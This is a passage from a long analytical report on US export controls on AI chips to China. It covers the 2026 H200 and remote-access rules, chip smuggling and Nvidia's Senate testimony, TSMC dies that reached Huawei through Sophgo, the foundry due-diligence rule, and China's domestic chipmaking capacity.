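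The US chip industry objected to the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called it "poorly calibrated" and argued that its quotas would cover mainstream products regardless of how customers used them. Allied governments also protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

The administration first refused H200 sales, then allowed them with conditions. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table shows how these limits separate the H200 from Nvidia's newer chips. The TPP values are calculated from published speeds.

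| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Licence for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | about 16,000 | 3,350 | Required since October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 16,000 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

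An exporter has to certify that American customers won't wait longer for their chips and that the order won't divert foundry capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so that many H200s would have increased their capacity by about half.

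The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. Before each shipment is exported, an independent American laboratory must also test samples from it in the United States. Because chips from Taiwan have to enter the country for testing, the government can charge an import tariff on them, even though the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. President Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the H200 and some similar chips the day before the BIS rule took effect.

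Nvidia said in February 2026 that the US government had approved small numbers of H200s for Chinese customers. The company said it had not yet earned any revenue from them and didn't know whether China would let them in.

### Chinese companies abroad

A Chinese company can also put its chips in another country. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is located.

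The Diffusion rule accidentally put this requirement in doubt. It moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licensing system, which BIS then declined to enforce. Exporters asked whether they could now sell without a licence to buyers such as a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, says they could not, because the requirement was older than the Diffusion rule. The guidance doesn't require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already have. BIS took a year to clear up the confusion, and the delay may have led some companies to think such sales were legal.

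The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore legally rent thousands of them from a foreign cloud company.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

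BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public can still comment. Comments close on 19 January 2027. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

The rule controls the chips instead of the rental of computing power, which leaves the old advice on cloud computing partly in place. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it receives the chips. BIS will review the applications case by case.

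Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

which would need about 1.1 megawatts, counting their share of the servers and other equipment. By the standards of the largest AI developers this is tiny. OpenAI used more than 2,000 times as much capacity at the end of 2025. But a patient developer could still do serious work with it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 750 such chips could provide in about five months.

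The limit also applies to the combined total of several data centres if their operator runs them as one linked system. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on the method for combining their sites.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in these countries if the exporter reports the sale. The following cases show how the two parts overlap. In each case, the chips exceed the TPP limit and no other exception applies.

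| Sale | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| To a Malaysian cloud company with only local customers | No licence | Licence |
| To an American company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but a report |
| To a Japanese cloud company that will rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | Licence |

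Whether a data centre needs a licence under the rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on where the data centre is, so one in Japan or Norway can need a licence. Press accounts differ on this scope. The summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centres "in arms-embargoed nations".

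Data centres that already provide that much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise BIS may restrict their future purchases. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have good grounds to object if BIS now treats their past rentals as violations.

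BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it doesn't see them as a comparable threat. This spares a large civilian business, but the chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS will need a way to check that customers use the chips as they said they would.

The rule also narrows the ways a foundry can show that a customer's design isn't a restricted AI chip, building on BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It repeals most of the Diffusion rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing a year and a half earlier. The repeal may bring little relief to companies in the five added countries, since they now need licences again, though without a national quota.

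### How much has leaked?

Some chips have certainly reached China illegally, but the total is much less certain. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth had arrived in the three months after the H20 restrictions.

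Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) compares his testimony with his earlier statements.

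Huang testified that Nvidia had followed all export controls and had never knowingly diverted chips. He blamed the supply chain, saying the smuggling happens several buyers away from Nvidia. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members, according to Mollman and Feldman.

The hearing focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating. He said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, and Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-sale list. The Justice Department is investigating too. Senators also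 raised a possible conflict of interest, because Huang had not told Nvidia's board or the government about a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He said he had given her no sensitive information about Nvidia.

It is still unclear what Nvidia knew and when. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told Nvidia about Megaspeed. An early warning would make the company's claim of ignorance harder to accept, while the lack of one would make the failure partly the government's. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

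The committee is also concerned about rented chips. In his opening statement, its chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). All three countries are on the new licence list. Scott called these arrangements workarounds, but many were probably legal before November 2026, so they show a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them.

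### What Congress has done

BIS and the president made all the changes since 2022 under existing law. Two bills in Congress would go further. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Korea Times reports that both bills have bipartisan support, but Congress was still considering them on 3 December 2026.

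Earlier attempts to legislate have also stalled or advanced only partway. In 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but negotiators removed that provision from the final law. The January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted a weaker form of it. The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use directly. This would give the policy a firmer legal basis than a rule that has to work through the export of the chips.

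### Do the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that US export controls work is how few accelerators Chinese companies own. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had provided 20–25% of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 20% share would have given them 4 million instead of roughly 1 million.

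This comparison probably overstates the effect. American companies have spent heavily on data centres since 2023, so China's share might have fallen anyway. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. But even 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would close only a sixth of the gap. Large-scale rental could close more of it, which helps explain why BIS turned to data centres in 2026.

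Chinese developers have described the shortage of chips as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. Smuggling also suggests a shortage, since buyers would hardly take legal risks and pay intermediaries if they could get enough equally good chips at home.

The effect on AI models is weaker and harder to isolate. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so its success is weak evidence of how well the tighter controls work. Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of each chip, and their models received about two-thirds of the traffic on the model-routing service OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter's users aren't typical, but that much use would be surprising if the controls had severely weakened Chinese AI.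 The controls seem to limit how many users a company can serve and how many large experiments it can run at once more than they prevent it from making a good model.

There is little public evidence on whether the controls slow China's armed forces. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) found that Chinese military buyers relied on American designs for nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify in purchase records from 2020. This supports the government's claim that the military uses such chips. But it also shows that some military orders are small, and export controls are much less likely to stop 100 chips than 100,000. Any military benefit probably comes from slowing the development of large general models that the armed forces could later use. BIS also gives this reason for restricting data centres.

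### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Nvidia's clearest cost came from the sudden restriction on the H20. The company took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of chips that quarter. China had accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the previous fiscal year. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He has an obvious interest, but the reported losses are consistent with a steep fall.

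Other American companies have lost money too. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that US suppliers to Chinese firms under export controls lost about $130 billion of stock market value in total. They also find that the suppliers' revenue and profitability fell, and that the suppliers found few new customers elsewhere to replace the lost ones. The study covers export controls on many technologies, so only part of the loss concerns AI chips.

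Export controls currently cost Nvidia less than the value of its lost Chinese orders, because accelerators are in short supply. If TSMC and the memory makers can supply only a fixed number of chips and other customers will buy them all, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China goes to someone else at a similar price. Nvidia's data centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. The cost would rise once supply caught up with demand, because Nvidia would then have chips to spare and Chinese customers might have moved to other suppliers.

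Nvidia's main strategic argument is that if Chinese developers can't get its chips, they will write software for domestic ones, and Chinese designers will get the revenue and experience they need to improve. The H800 and H20 kept many of these developers on CUDA, and each new restriction gave them another reason to leave it. Crosignani and colleagues point to signs that China has responded to controls by investing more in its own technology.

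Selling more American chips wouldn't necessarily prevent this. China was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, and its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again. The effect also depends on whether Chinese buyers are short of chips. Suppose they want 3 million accelerators and Chinese manufacturers can make only 1 million. If Nvidia sells them another million, Huawei and its Chinese competitors can still sell everything they make, and China ends up with twice as many accelerators. If domestic supply later reached 3 million, every Nvidia chip would replace a Chinese one, and the case for selling would be much stronger.

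In late 2025 Huawei shipped the equivalent of about 132,000 H100s a quarter, less than a twentieth of what Nvidia shipped. That suggests China is short of AI chips, so American sales would for now add more to its computing power than they would take away from Chinese chipmakers. Sales could still keep more developers on CUDA, but only if Chinese companies expected the supply to last, and few can count on that after the reversals on the H20 and the H200.

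## How did a chip ordered by a Bitmain affiliate end up in a Huawei processor?

Many of the accelerators that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 probably contained processor dies from TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The dies appear to have reached Huawei through Sophgo, the company that took over Bitmain's AI chips. Sophgo denies any dealings with Huawei, and it is still unclear what its managers knew. Perhaps 3 million dies reached Huawei this way, and the US government responded by changing what a foundry must check before it ships an advanced chip.

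### Sophgo's ties to Bitmain

Asia Times reports that Micree Zhan, Bitmain's co-founder, set up Sophgo in April 2019, while eeNews Europe's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain related AI developer after Huawei find* describes it as a 2020 spin-off from Bitmain. They may both be right, because Bitmain still had its own AI staff in January 2020 and could have moved the business into Sophgo later that year. Besides the Sophon chips, Sophgo designs processors based on RISC-V, a set of basic chip instructions that anyone may use without a licence fee.

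Zhan has a large minority stake in Sophgo. Peddie puts it at about 22%. TMTPost, a Chinese news site cited by TrendForce, traced the shares through several layers of companies and found that Zhan had over 20% and Zhao Hong'ai, Sophgo's legal representative, had about 30%.

Peddie reports that Sophgo and Bitmain also shared domain registries and that Sophgo wrote to the US Federal Communications Commission from a Bitmain email address in 2023. So the companies were not fully separate at the time of the disputed orders, but the email address is not evidence that anyone at Bitmain knew about the orders.

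### From a teardown to the blacklist

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and tightened the rules on foreign-made chips in 2020, after which TSMC stopped supplying the company. Huawei then needed another foundry to make its Ascend AI accelerators. Some reports said that SMIC made one of them, the Ascend 910B.

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined a 910B in 2024. Analysts who do this work remove the package, photograph the die and measure features such as the spacing between transistor gates. These dimensions differ between foundries, so analysts can use them to identify who made a chip and on which process. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had concluded the die came from TSMC.

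Huawei and TSMC both denied having worked together in recent years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* suggested that TSMC might have made the chips before the ban and Huawei might have stored them. That explanation became less likely within days, when Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* says the ordered chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei.

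Sophgo responded on 27 October. It said it had "never engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei", had always followed US export controls, and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it.

In November, according to Reuters, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips to Chinese customers from the 11th. The order covered chips made on 7 nm and newer processes, including chips designed by companies with no known link to Huawei. The department sent the order as a letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a rule.

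The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), names 14 companies in China and two in Singapore, half of them with Sophgo or Sophon in their names or aliases. Some accounts wrongly date the listing to December 2024, possibly because BIS listed about 140 other organisations that month and PhoneArena's *Chinese firm whose chip was found in Huawei's AI processor* reported the plan to list Sophgo about a month before President Biden left office.

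BIS says it listed the companies because they supported the development of advanced chips that help China build advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems. Its other grounds are that they supply Chinese public security agencies and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". The public security claim is easy to believe, since Bitmain already had customers in that field in 2018.

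The notice doesn't say that Sophgo passed chips to Huawei, and BIS didn't have to prove that it did. By law, BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The main consequence for Sophgo is that TSMC now needs a US licence to make any chip for it, even a simple one for a security camera, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one.

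### What is established and what is alleged

| Claim | Public evidence | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC made a die found in the Ascend 910B | TechInsights' analysis and TSMC's response | Strong |
| Sophgo ordered a matching die | Reuters' sources and a congressional letter | Fairly strong |
| Sophgo knowingly ordered it for Huawei | The congressional letter | Disputed by Sophgo |
| TSMC knew that Huawei was the real customer | None | Unsupported |
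| Bitmain took part | A shared founder, an email address and web domains | Very weak |

In the congressional letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), calls Sophgo a Huawei "front company" that ordered wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them. This accusation goes well beyond the Entity List notice. Moolenaar may have seen evidence that is not public, but he cites SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, for the chips and their value.

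The answer depends largely on who designed the die. If Huawei did, Sophgo must have received the design file from Huawei or from someone else who had it, which is hard to reconcile with Sophgo's denial of even an indirect relationship with Huawei. An intermediary could have hidden where the design came from, although a chip company would normally want to know what it was paying TSMC to make. Sophgo's report to TSMC might settle this, but it isn't public. TechInsights released its detailed findings only to subscribers, and a short statement from TechInsights (2025) confirms that it analysed the 910B but doesn't name the manufacturer.

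heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* points out that involvement with Huawei would be surprising because Bitmain depends on TSMC for its mining chips. This is a good reason to doubt that Bitmain's management approved the scheme. It is a weaker argument about Sophgo, whose managers and other shareholders had less to lose from a breach between TSMC and Bitmain.

### How many dies did Huawei get?

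Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. They put shipments of finished accelerators at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Of the 2025 shipments, 653,000 were the newer 910C, which contains two dies. The remaining 152,000 needed one die each, so the total for 2025 is

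2 × 653,000 + 152,000 = 1,458,000 dies

Most of the 2024 accelerators were single-die 910Bs. Huawei needed 507,000 dies that year if all of them were, or about 760,000 if nearly half were 910Cs. Over the two years together, it needed between 1.97 million and 2.22 million dies, fewer than the estimated stock.

Some dies fail during packaging, and the stock may have been smaller than SemiAnalysis thinks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that US officials put the stock at more than 2 million dies. The table shows how much of the two years' output the stock could supply under each estimate, assuming either no losses or the loss of a quarter of the dies.

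| Stock estimate | Losses | Usable dies | Share of 2024–25 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million | None | 2.9 million | All, with 0.7 to 0.9 million left |
| 2.9 million | 25% | 2.2 million | 98% to 100% |
| 2 million | None | 2 million | 90% to 100% |
| 2 million | 25% | 1.5 million | 68% to 76% |

TSMC's dies could therefore have covered most or all of Huawei's output, even on the lower estimate. Patel and colleagues say that the shipments also included dies from SMIC, but they credit the TSMC stock with sustaining Huawei through 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still struggling to increase production.

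In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months. That fits the calculation, since at the 2025 rate of about 120,000 dies a month, the 0.7 to 0.9 million left over in the first row would last until the middle or late summer of 2026. In a December 2025 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China also said the available evidence suggested that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea rather than China (*Moolenaar*, 2025).

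Moolenaar's 2026 letter values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die. That figure is plausible for large 7 nm dies, but it also comes from SemiAnalysis, so it doesn't independently confirm the die count.

### Why a foundry may not know its customer

A foundry knows who placed an order and who paid for it, but much of what it knows about the chip's purpose comes from the customer. Before 2025 it also relied heavily on the customer's word about performance, so a dishonest customer could describe an AI accelerator as a slower chip.

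In the January 2025 foundry rule, BIS explains why such a lie can be hard to detect. A foundry has difficulty working out a chip's performance from its design file, and a contract may forbid it to analyse confidential parts of that file. The foundry also may not see the finished product, because another company often does the packaging.

Transistor counts are easier to check. BIS estimates the number on a die as

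transistors = density × area

where the density is what the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. Take an illustrative 7 nm die of 450 mm² with 90 million transistors per square millimetre. It has about 40.5 billion.

Under guidance from October 2023, a foundry had to investigate further if a product contained more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The die in the example has fewer than 50 billion transistors and no HBM when it leaves the foundry. A packaging company could then join two of these dies and add HBM to make an accelerator with 81 billion transistors. TrendForce quotes an unnamed industry source who says Huawei used a similar route, in which proxy companies obtained the chips from TSMC and brought them to China for packaging.

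TSMC had some possible warning signs. The Sophon chips whose manufacturing process is public were made on 28 nm or 12 nm, and most went into cameras and other small devices, so an order for millions of large 7 nm dies was a big step up. The design also resembled a chip TSMC had made for Huawei a few years earlier. But a large order from a Bitmain affiliate may not have looked strange, because Bitmain had ordered 7 nm mining chips since 2018 and $500 million was only about 0.3% of TSMC's revenue in 2023 and 2024. TSMC hasn't publicly explained what checks it made.

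### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS published the foundry rule on the same day as the Sophgo listing, and companies had to comply from 31 January 2025. Reuters reporter Alper describes the rule as a response to the revelations about Sophgo. BIS refers to the listing as the "Foundry Entity List rule", which suggests officials saw the two as parts of one response.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip on a 16 nm, 14 nm or newer process is a restricted data centre chip. It can ship the chip as an unrestricted one only if it can rebut that presumption. The January 2025 version offered these ways to do so:

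| Basis | Condition |
|---|---|
| Approved designer | BIS has vetted the company |
| Authorised designer | Headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, no Chinese parent, and quarterly reports from the foundry |
| Packaging by the foundry | Done outside China and other embargoed countries, with fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished chip |
| Packaging by an approved company | Fewer than 30 billion transistors, confirmed by the packaging company |

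For a chip without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The first list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, and Block, an American payments company that also designs bitcoin-mining chips. Another 24 companies are on the list of approved packagers.

Under these rules Sophgo couldn't have become an approved or authorised designer, because its headquarters are in China. Its die would also have failed the transistor test if it resembled the one in the example. TSMC would then have had to apply for a licence, and American officials would have seen the order before the chips left Taiwan.

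For authorised designers, the foundry must also complete a form about the customer, stating, for example, whether the company seems legitimate, whether anyone appears to be overpaying, and whether the final address belongs to a freight forwarder. If a warning sign is unresolved, the foundry must investigate before it ships. Since 13 April 2026, designers can use the authorised category only after they have applied for approval, and for no more than 180 days.

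The rule is better at detecting false technical descriptions than false identities, because a packaging company can count the dies itself but can be fooled by a form that a well-prepared shell company has filled in. BIS relies on its own vetting to catch such companies.

### A year and a half of doubt

The Trump administration soon weakened the foundry rule, apparently by accident. That rule specified which chips companies had to treat as restricted, but it was the AI Diffusion rule that required a licence to send them almost anywhere in the world. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion rule, foundries could argue that they no longer needed a licence to send bare dies to an unvetted designer in, say, Malaysia, although they still needed one to ship directly to China.

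In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to BIS that this had recreated the conditions Huawei exploited. She noted that BIS first posted a guidance document in June under a file name that included "fdd", apparently short for foundry due diligence, and then renamed the file. The document didn't mention the foundry problem. The original file name suggests officials had considered addressing it, but this is thin evidence.

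Moolenaar raised the same concern in August. He wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule anyway. If so, the gap may have done little harm, but it made the controls depend on the foundries' caution.

BIS resolved most of the doubt with its rule of November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule keeps the presumption and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made advanced chips. It also limits how foundries can rebut the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. ETNews (2026), a South Korean technology newspaper, says the aim is to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through shell companies in other countries. It also says the rule could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

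The effects may reach well beyond AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a threat to the supply of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. The 16 nm process is more than ten years old, and many ordinary products use chips made with it or a newer one. A foundry that faces a large penalty for one mistake has good reason to hold back harmless chips until it is sure of the rules.

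### Has TSMC paid a penalty?

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China still called a $1 billion penalty "potential" and mentioned no settlement.

The $1 billion figure is probably a legal maximum rather than a forecast, because BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, which was $500 million. Other cases involving Huawei have ended with smaller penalties. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that the German company agreed to pay half the value of its sales. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, settled in 2023 for $300 million, or 27% of the roughly $1.1 billion in sales at issue. At those rates, TSMC would pay $250 million or about $136 million.

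BIS usually reduces a penalty when a company reports its own violation. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says TSMC went to the US government only after TechInsights published its findings. That timing could weaken TSMC's claim to leniency. BIS would also have to weigh the penalty against TSMC's importance to American chip designers and its investment in Arizona.

### Bitmain in the United States

The January 2025 notice doesn't list Bitmain or Zhan. The suspended rule on companies at least half owned by listed organisations probably wouldn't apply to Bitmain either. Zhan owns shares in both Bitmain and Sophgo, but he isn't listed, and there is no public sign that Sophgo owns any of Bitmain.

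Bitmain still has reason to distance itself from the blacklisted Sophgo, because the United States is now one of its most important markets. Bitmain makes roughly four-fifths of the world's specialised bitcoin-mining equipment. The Wire China reports that it is trying to shed its ties to Sophgo and become "more American", and Bloomberg reported in 2025 that it planned to open its first American factory.

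In August 2025, American Bitcoin, a mining company that the president's son Eric Trump co-founded that year, agreed to buy about 16,000 Bitmain machines for around $314 million. The deal gives the president's family a financial interest in a supplier that his administration may have to investigate or restrict, but it isn't evidence that the family has influenced any decision about Bitmain.

According to Bloomberg, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security led an investigation into whether someone could control Bitmain's machines remotely, to spy or to sabotage the power grid. Bitmain denied that it could do this.

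The concern goes back to at least 2017, when developers found code in Bitmain's software that would have let the company shut down customers' machines remotely. Bitmain said the code was an unfinished feature to help owners deal with theft, and released an update to remove it. In May 2024 President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell a bitcoin mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, partly because of the mine's foreign equipment.

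Grid sabotage seems a more realistic worry than spying through the mining itself, which involves almost no private data. A modern mining machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so switching off 100,000 at once would remove 350 megawatts of demand, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Grid operators prepare for sudden changes of that size, but several in quick succession would be harder to handle. An attacker would need working remote access to the machines, and Bloomberg did not report that investigators had found such access.

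The new foundry rule may affect Bitmain sooner than any security investigation. Bitmain's recent mining chips use processes newer than 16 nm, so TSMC has to presume that they are restricted too. That presumption should be easy to rebut, because the chips are tiny and have far fewer than 30 billion transistors. But Bitmain is a Chinese designer, and it would lose the supply of its main product, at least for a time, if TSMC's reported pause included mining chips.

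## How far can China supply itself, and what can it withhold?

China has several companies that design AI accelerators and one large foundry, SMIC, that can manufacture them. In late 2026 they still supplied much less computing power than Chinese buyers wanted, and memory was probably scarcer than processor dies. But other countries depend on China for gallium, almost all of which it refines, and in October 2026 its government proposed controls on exports of AI technology.

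### The designers and their foundries

Huawei, which also makes phones and telecoms equipment, is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) cites a projection that Huawei's Ascend chips will have about 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. Huawei's main domestic rival is Cambricon, which is popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. China's other big internet companies have their own chip designers or hold shares in one.

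| Designer | Owner or main backer | Foundry for an early AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Owned by its employees | TSMC, 7 nm |
| Cambricon | Listed in Shanghai | TSMC, 7 nm |
| Enflame | Tencent is a large shareholder | GlobalFoundries, 12 nm |
| Kunlunxin | Baidu | Samsung, 14 nm |
| T-Head | Alibaba | TSMC, 12 nm |
| Biren | Independent | TSMC, 7 nm |

All six companies began with a foreign foundry. American controls have since blocked most access to foreign foundries for advanced AI chips, so the designers now compete for capacity at SMIC, a Shanghai foundry on the Entity List since 2020. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators and phone processors. Most of the other designers don't say who makes their newest chips.

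Demand isn't limiting China's AI chipmakers. Biren's revenue in the first half of 2026 rose nearly 2,000% from a year earlier, to $183.9 million, although that implies a base of only about $9 million.

### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC can't buy EUV machines because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. It uses older deep-ultraviolet machines instead. The finest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure has a width of

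R = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25. The best deep-ultraviolet machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which gives about 36 nm. With gaps as wide as the lines, neighbouring lines are at least 72 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. A 7 nm process needs its finest wires about 40 nm apart, and a 5 nm process about 30 nm.

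To get around the limit, engineers print every second line with one mask and the rest with another, reducing the spacing to 36 nm. A spacing of 30 nm takes at least three passes. Alternatively, they coat the sides of each printed line with another material, remove the original line and use the two thin walls that remain as a finer pattern. This avoids one alignment problem but requires more coating and etching steps, and more masks to cut the lines to length.

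The extra steps reduce both yield and output. Suppose a chip needs 30 more passes than it would with EUV, and each pass succeeds on 99% of the dies. Then 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, of the dies survive the extra passes, before any other defects. If each wafer needs 90 exposures instead of 60, the same machines finish a third fewer wafers.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of the Ascend 910C dies from SMIC were usable, about twice the share of a year earlier. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor on a process denser than its 7 nm one, though less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. Phone chips are small, so this doesn't show that SMIC could make large accelerator dies the same way at a bearable cost.

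### How many wafers can SMIC make?

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on 7 nm and newer processes by the end of that year, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and some reports suggest their combined output could overtake SMIC's. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

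Much of that equipment comes from abroad. When Washington announces new controls, Japan and the Netherlands usually follow months later or not at all, so Chinese companies have time to stockpile. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980, a deep-ultraviolet lithography machine good enough to make 7 nm chips.

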